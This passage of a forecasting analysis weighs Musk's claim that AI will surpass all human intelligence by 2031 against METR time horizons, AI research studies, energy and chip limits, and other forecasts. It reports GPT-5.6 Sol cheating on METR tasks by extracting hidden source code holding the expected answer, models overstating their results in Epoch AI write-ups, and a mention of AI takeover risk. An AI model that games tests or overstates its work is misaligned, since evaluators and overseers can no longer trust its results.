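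Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and faster recently. In January METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days for models released since 2023. That month the record was about five hours, and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a middle estimate of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. She soon revised her view in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By early March METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

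By summer, the test could no longer measure the latest models reliably. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust, and it had already warned that its tasks were unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours.

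METR therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about a working week and puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so the model reached the top of Cotra's range in September, but the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

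The doubling time is more trustworthy than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that amounts to only four or five months of progress at the current pace.

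AI models performed much less impressively on METR's open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their test designs have improved somewhat, with METR rating those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

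A plausible cause of the gap is that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the answer in seconds, but badly when nobody knows for months whether a decision was right, as with the choice of a new research direction.

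### Success rates in real work

Unlike most work, test tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, because an experienced employee knows the project and would be faster. So figures from inside the AI companies are a useful check on test results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how well coding agents do work assigned by the company's researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that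 runs finished models.

Ramez Naam, a writer and technology investor, believes that AI companies' internal results refute the most dramatic forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares those results with time horizons that he estimated from benchmark scores, using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. According to the benchmark estimates, the best models of September should have managed tasks of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. Naam also found that this internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

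The 80 percent standard may exaggerate the gap. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks employees assign are impossible. If more than a fifth are, even a perfect agent could not reach 80 percent. This is consistent with OpenAI's data, in which success falls only from 80 percent at 12 minutes to 46 percent at two to four hours, so length cannot be the main reason for failure. Missing information, vague instructions and impossible requests would all produce a curve that starts low and declines slowly. Employees also assign harder work as agents improve, which holds down the measured success rate.

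Even so, another test is consistent with Naam's argument. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

### Mathematics and original research

Mathematics provides the best evidence for Musk's forecast. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a forum post by djbinder (2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than between 1992 and 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results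 of the past decade. These figures did not support the common suspicion that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight.

The count comes close to the standard of solving important problems several times faster than researchers did before AI. In mathematics, AI has arguably met that standard more than four years before Musk's deadline. The pace cannot continue on the same list, because at 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would be solved by the end of 2027. The remaining problems are also likely to be harder than those solved first.

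The studies disagree on whether AI can do equally well in AI research. That ability matters even more for the forecast, because recursive self-improvement depends on it.

The most favorable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests whether a model can choose good experiments. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or human expert decided what to try and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent carried out every experiment, so that programming skill would not affect the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 experts. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

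This result is impressive because compute for experiments is expensive, and a researcher who needs fewer experiments can make faster progress on the same hardware. But the trend cannot continue until 2031. Eighteen more doublings would make AI several hundred thousand times as efficient as the best expert, which is impossible because no researcher can do better than choosing the right experiment on the first try.

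Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gave two models a harder task in October. They had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability to invent one.

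*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of failure. The study gave an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training examples. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to pay for its own running costs, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

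The agent failed because it gave up good ideas too early, not because of poor engineering. In the study of personas, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In both runs it tested its most ambitious idea on too little data, dropped it, and switched to a weaker one. It finished with more than half of its money unspent. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected it to get stuck in errors, but it ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and reviewed the literature.

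The agent also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agent's own reviews never recommended acceptance, but it added caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to different ones. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to explain them.

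These studies' results probably differ for two reasons. First, Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed, and at 2026's rate of progress a few months matter. Second, TasteVal required a model to choose efficient experiments for a task it was given, while Kirgis and colleagues also left the agent to decide what would count as a good answer. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI, observed a similar limit when it let agents experiment with training methods without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose, carried out and interpreted experiments, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

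The ability to judge research ideas is hard to measure because researchers often disagree about which ideas are good. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of research proposals that AI safety researchers had compared. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the recorded preferences 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

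### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Musk's claim that recursive self-improvement has begun is true in the weak sense that AI agents do a large share of the work at the companies that build AI, which helps produce better agents. Recursive self-improvement in the strong sense would mean an AI designing its successor without human help. Anthropic said in June that this had not happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", The Decoder reported. Anthropic also estimated that people still made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model called Luna in the summer.

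OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier post in the same series, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Ten weeks later, OpenAI published a success rate of 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, which means the intern can do such work, but not reliably. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

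According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, agents at OpenAI now put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. This does not make research four times as fast, because a project moves only as quickly as the parts that AI does not speed up. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by:

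speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

If agents do 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, the project takes a little more than a quarter of the original time. Even if they did that 80 percent instantly, the project would go only five times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing.

The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. According to Newsroom America's summary, AI might be doubling Anthropic's rate of progress. Outsiders cannot check this well because the published version is heavily redacted. Naam complains that Anthropic had METR remove the most compelling evidence.

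Doubling the speed of research would have a large effect, but it is not a gain on top of the trends. If AI was already speeding up research in 2026, that year's short doubling times already include the benefit. Recursive self-improvement would bring the predicted outcome closer only if progress accelerated beyond that pace. Such acceleration would produce a drop like the one in METR's doubling time, from more than six months over the long run to about 3.6 months. But rapidly growing budgets would have a similar effect, and the data do not separate the two.

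Whether AI is advancing fast enough may depend on how much of its development requires original research, a question Kirgis and colleagues raise. Nobody outside the companies knows the answer. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores through thousands of small experiments, today's agents already have most of the skills they need. If it depends on occasional new ideas, the failures of 2026 are serious. The transformer, the main design behind today's language models, was one such idea, and it came from a paper that eight people published in 2017.

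### Power, chips, money and slow experiments

Electricity is the limit Musk talks about most. On Carlsmith's central estimate, matching all human brains would take the equivalent of about 4 billion H100 chips. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If the energy efficiency of chips improves by 30 to 40 percent a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips made in 2030 would need roughly 400 to 700 gigawatts to do the same computation. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average. Building that much generating capacity by 2031 would be extraordinary, which is why Musk wants to put AI data centers in space.

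But the plan for space is no easier. When SpaceX acquired xAI in February, it calculated that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts a year. According to SpaceX, all the rockets in the world carried about 3,000 tons to orbit in 2025. Launching a million tons a year would take 10,000 flights carrying 100 tons each, or more than one an hour. Musk also predicts that within five years, the AI launched each year will exceed all the AI on Earth. That would require launching several million tons a year if AI on the ground also grew as fast as his forecast needs.

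Heat is a smaller problem for data centers in orbit than critics often suppose, though the radiators and solar panels would be huge. A flat radiator at 60 degrees Celsius gives off about 1.4 kilowatts per square meter from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt data center would need about 0.7 square kilometers of radiators, plus about 3 square kilometers of solar panels. Repairs are a harder problem, because technicians cannot easily replace a failed chip in orbit. Training a large model also requires very fast connections between thousands of chips, so satellites are better suited to running finished models. They could free up power on the ground for training, but they are unlikely to make much difference to total compute before 2030.

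Orbital data centers would not relieve the shortage of chips. At the G20 meeting, Musk cited yearly growth of 40 to 50 percent. If that refers to the number of chips, and chip performance improves by about 30 percent a year, total compute grows about 1.9-fold a year and would not match all human brains until 2034. Epoch AI measured faster growth, 2.5-fold a year, so Musk's forecast looks less likely on his own figure than on independent data.

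Money may become the tightest limit, since compute can keep growing at its current pace only if yearly spending on it rises at least tenfold by 2031. Investors were becoming less willing to fund that growth in late 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue. Fortune reported in December that the company's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. The boom could continue after one weak season, but spending cannot grow tenfold without much higher revenue or great confidence that revenue will come.

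The cost of AI research is rising too. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. Over 250 working days, that would come to almost $6 million, far more than most researchers earn in a year. Companies will pay that much for their most productive people, but at that price they can't yet replace every researcher with agents.

Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time, regardless of the researcher's skill. Training a leading model occupies a large data center for weeks or months, and an idea that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one. Agents can plan the next experiment in minutes, but they still have to wait for the last one to finish. Choosing better experiments, a skill TasteVal measures, reduces how many they need to run but not how long each one takes.

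Developers could also decide to slow down. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for a slowdown because of the risks.

### What the trends imply for 2031

If time horizons keep doubling, they will become longer than any human project could be. The table below starts from a time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It uses three doubling times: the long-run one, the one METR calculated for models released since 2023, and the most recent one. It counts 2,000 working hours as a year.

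| Doubling time | September 2027 | September 2028 | September 2029 | May 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 4 weeks | 3 months | 1 year | 9 years |
| 130.8 days | 7 weeks | 1 year | 7 years | 180 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 weeks | 2 years | 20 years | 1,000 years |

Even on the slowest of these trends, AI in 2031 would have a 50 percent chance of completing a software project that would take one person nine years. The projections are much lower if they start from the time horizon inside OpenAI. Twelve minutes at 80 percent success would grow to about two working weeks by May 2031 at the slowest rate, and to about five years at the fastest. Depending on the starting point and rate, AI in 2031 could therefore resemble anything from a dependable junior employee to something with no human equivalent.

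None of these figures can be converted into a share of all human intelligence. A time horizon measures how long a single task can be, whereas humanity's total depends on how much work gets done. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one, but humanity does most of its mental work that way. The world's workers put in 1,000 years of labor about every nine seconds, nearly all of it on tasks that take hours or days. AI with a time horizon of a few weeks could exceed that total if it ran in enough copies and covered enough kinds of work. Even a time horizon of 1,000 years in software would not show that AI could do most people's jobs.

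The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether going from one year to ten will be harder or easier than either, because METR has no tasks that long.

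*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. No measure of AI has a scale like temperature's, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. A steady exponential on a chart may therefore correspond to slowing or accelerating progress in what people care about. Charts can show that one model is better than another, but not that AI is a given fraction of the way to surpassing humanity.

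Other signs before 2031 would be more informative than another doubling of the time horizon. If the original authors began to accept agents' work in experiments like those of Kirgis and colleagues, the most important known weakness would be disappearing. A rise in the 80 percent time horizon inside AI companies from minutes to days would show that agents had become dependable in real work. The schedule for automated research is also easy to check, since Musk thought research could be fully automated as early as 2027 and OpenAI is aiming for March 2028. If people still choose the research directions at the leading companies at the end of 2029, AI will have less than a year and a half to go from assisting human researchers to surpassing humanity as a whole.

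## How the forecast compares with those of other forecasters

Some heads of AI companies and some full-time forecasters expect AI to overtake people two or three years before Musk's date of May 2031, while the median expert on a large panel expects an easier milestone around 2050. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they are also predicting different events. A date is therefore of little use without a definition of the event and the month the forecast was made. The month matters more than usual because in November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates much earlier.

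One prominent forecast of AGI doesn't define the term. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended the nine predictions in his State of AI Report, published on 8 October 2026, with the words "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score that a year later. Benaich scores his predictions more strictly than most, requiring every condition to come true, and he counted two of his previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But even a strict scorer needs a definition of AGI, and Musk's forecast has the same defect because it doesn't define the "sum of human intelligence".

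### Heads of AI companies

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has made almost the same forecast as Musk, but for an earlier date. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he said that by the end of 2028 "more of the world's intellectual capacity" could be inside data centers than outside them (*Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Nearly all the intellectual capacity outside data centers is human, so Altman was in effect predicting that AI could exceed the sum of human intelligence almost two and a half years before Musk's deadline.

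He presented this as a possibility, adding, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration" (Sharma, 2026, *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*). According to Outlook Business, he also said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Fortune reported in March that he had repeated the data center forecast, again for late 2028.

Altman did not define intellectual capacity, but his date looks too early if it is measured by compute. If AI compute doubles every nine months, it will grow 16-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. The total would then equal about 640 million human brains on Carlsmith's central estimate, or 8 percent of humanity. Altman would be right on this measure only if a brain were equivalent to no more than about 8×10^13 FLOP/s, which is in the lower part of Carlsmith's range. He could also be right on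 some other measure, such as the number of open problems solved.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, uses a different milestone, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that AI this capable might be only one or two years away but could also take much longer. Fortune linked Altman's remark to Anthropic's image of a data center with the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

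Amodei's 50 million AI geniuses would probably meet Musk's July standard, that AI does everything better than people. They might not meet his May standard, that AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence, because 50 million is less than 1 percent of the world's population. Even if each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do the work of only 500 million people. Amodei could therefore be right about 2027 or 2028 even if AI doesn't meet the May standard by then.

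Executives who need to raise money have a reason to predict rapid progress, but their employees tend to agree with them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Both groups expected AI agents to become better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but academics were more doubtful that progress would then become explosive. Company researchers may know more, since they use models that outsiders have not seen, but people who expect explosive progress may also be more likely to join these companies.

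### The AI Futures Project

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gave new dates for two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027.

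The second milestone is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. This milestone is very close to what Musk described to The Economist in July, so the disagreement here is about speed. The project's forecasters consider it quite possible that AI will reach Musk's standard more than three years before his deadline.

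The main reason for these early dates is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even using the most aggressive version of their model, they had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4 percent.

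They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. One method extrapolates AI's skill at choosing research directions and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. A third uses Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated and gives late 2027. When they ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date was February 2027.

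These methods depend heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI itself would account for only about a 1.2-fold speedup, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

The project's dates have also changed a lot in a short time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the group expected the harder milestone of a superhuman researcher even sooner than that. These forecasters deserve credit for revising their dates in both directions, but another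 surprising report could easily lead them to do so again.

The AI Futures Project said in an August update that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Musk's forecast has no such condition. The project's forecasters want companies to pause or slow down. If companies did so and AI had not surpassed people by May 2031, Musk would be wrong, but the project's forecast would remain untested.

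Other writers changed their views after the METR report but did not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slowed development. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, the closest of these dates to Musk's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

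### Expert panels and surveys

Larger groups of experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the answers they gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

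LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

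Multiplying 80 percent by 25 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, so the chance by 2031 must be lower. Yet LEAP's definition is easier to meet than Musk's standard, because AI has to beat nine out of ten professionals instead of the best person, and can fail at a tenth of the tasks. But waiting until most of the panel agrees could delay the date by years, and the limit on costs makes the definition stricter. These differences don't explain a gap of almost two decades, so most of the disagreement must be about how fast AI will improve. The experts answered months before the mathematical results of autumn 2026 and METR's report on Anthropic.

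Another problem with surveys of AI researchers is that small changes in wording produce very different dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. On average, they saw a 10 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the equivalent date in a survey a year before.

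The researchers' date for a 50 percent chance was 2047 when the question was about machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 when it was about automating every occupation. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as evidence that framing strongly affects such surveys. Quoting only 2047 against Musk leaves out that the same researchers also gave a date 85 years after his.

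The newest survey in the series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, presents answers from 2024, before most of the progress in agents and mathematics. The phrase "sooner than we thought" in its title fits a wider trend. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years, though it considers none of the groups especially reliable.

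Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, also provides dates. Its best-known AGI question requires a system that can, among other things, use suitable robotic hardware to assemble a complicated model car. The predicted dates therefore depend partly on robotics and aren't directly comparable with LEAP's or with Musk's forecast for AI.

For a date as early as 2031, the chance of a sudden acceleration matters more than the median year. METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters about this in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster an 8 percent chance, that six years' worth of progress would soon fit into two, which would triple the rate of progress. METR later estimated a doubling for Anthropic, with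 a tripling at the upper end of its range, so an outcome that most of these forecasters considered unlikely no longer looks very unlikely.

The table below lists the dated forecasts next to Musk's. It gives the middle estimate unless it states otherwise.

| Forecaster | Issued | Method | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2026 | Personal judgment | Millions of AI "geniuses" in a data center | Perhaps 2027 or 2028 |
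| Altman | February 2026 | Personal judgment | More intellectual capacity inside data centers than outside | Possibly by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Models and judgment | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | Personal judgment | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Musk | May 2026 | Personal judgment | AI exceeds the sum of all human intelligence | May 2031 |
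| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Survey | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at 90 percent of non-physical tasks | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Survey | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Survey | Machines outperform humans in every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Survey | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |

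### What the doubters dispute

The best-known doubters usually give reasons instead of dates. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accepts that machines could one day surpass people but doubts that today's methods will be enough, because neural networks become unreliable when a problem differs too much from their training examples. He thinks AI also needs explicit rules and symbols, like those in traditional software.

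In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that there would be no AGI by 2029, and proposed five tests. They included understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet. AI has since made far more progress on the coding and proof tests than on the cooking test.

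Marcus has badly underestimated AI in mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in the field. Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", but Schmidt turned out to be right (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). This error weakens Marcus's claim that neural networks cannot handle new problems, though less so for work whose results a computer cannot check.

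Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that systems trained mainly on text don't understand the physical world, and that progress requires models that learn to predict the consequences of actions. He also dislikes the term "general intelligence", because human intelligence is specialized. *AGI Forecasting* quotes his remark to Time that "It almost always takes longer". If LeCun is right, AI could master everything people do at a computer and still lack much of what a child knows about objects and movement. Whether that would count against Musk's forecast depends on whether he counts such knowledge as part of human intelligence.

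Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether it is useful to forecast when AI will surpass human intelligence. They describe AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, whose effects will take decades because people and organizations adapt slowly. They think the important question is how much power people give to AI, not how intelligent it is. Kapoor also took part in the experiment in which human experts rejected an AI agent's two research papers.

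Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first prediction is fairly easy to check because the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that tracks how accurately language models predict real events. If teams of people still forecast as well as the best AI in May 2031, Musk's statement that AI can do everything better will be false.

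A newer group of doubters accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but does not expect superintelligence to follow quickly. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR studied only AI research. To become equally good at other work, AI may need data from those fields, which it could not get by running more experiments on itself. Tadepalli also thinks more compute for experiments may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader case against runaway self-improvement.

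Tadepalli's objection is the most relevant to Musk because his measure covers every field. An AI that had mastered AI research by 2028 would have about three years to learn medicine, law, teaching and everything else. That might be enough if most of the knowledge is already in books or can come from simulations, but probably not if the AI had to learn from patients, pupils and courtrooms, which would produce new information no faster than they do now.

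### Whether AI has advanced faster than expected

Musk says that AI is advancing faster than most people realize. The fairest way to test this claim is to compare past forecasts with results, because a forecast for 2050 cannot be checked yet.

The largest such comparison began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyzes the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, but both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, language models scored much higher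 than participants had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

Later forecasts were also often too low, even though the forecasters had seen ChatGPT and its successors. Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours and joined LEAP in August 2025, compared his and others' forecasts with 18 months of results. He had expected faster progress than most panelists, but still greatly underestimated it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems.

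Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also expected scores to rise by a similar number of points each year. At low scores, they tend to multiply instead, so going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20.

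Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake of expecting too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions about AI, of which five had resolved by September. Only one of the five came true, and the other four, including one of Musk's, all expected too much too soon. The website deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so their success rate does not apply to forecasts in general.

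Even careful forecasters have sometimes expected faster progress than occurred. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. If progress had been that fast, he explained, AI might already have had a 50 percent time horizon of 8 hours. Instead, progress was only somewhat faster than before.

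| Question | Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3 percent, experts 8.6 percent | Happened in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32 percent | 94 percent by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23 percent | 53 percent by the end of 2025 | Todd |
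| Longest 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | Most panelists: 4 percent | 5.7 percent | Todd |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
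| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | By October 2026 | Todd |
| 50 percent time horizon in August 2025 | Greenblatt's fast case: 8 hours | About 2 hours 17 minutes | Greenblatt |
| AI writes 90 percent of code in 2025 | Amodei: yes | No | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Altman: yes | No | AI Forecast Ledger |
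| Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton: yes | No | AI Forecast Ledger |

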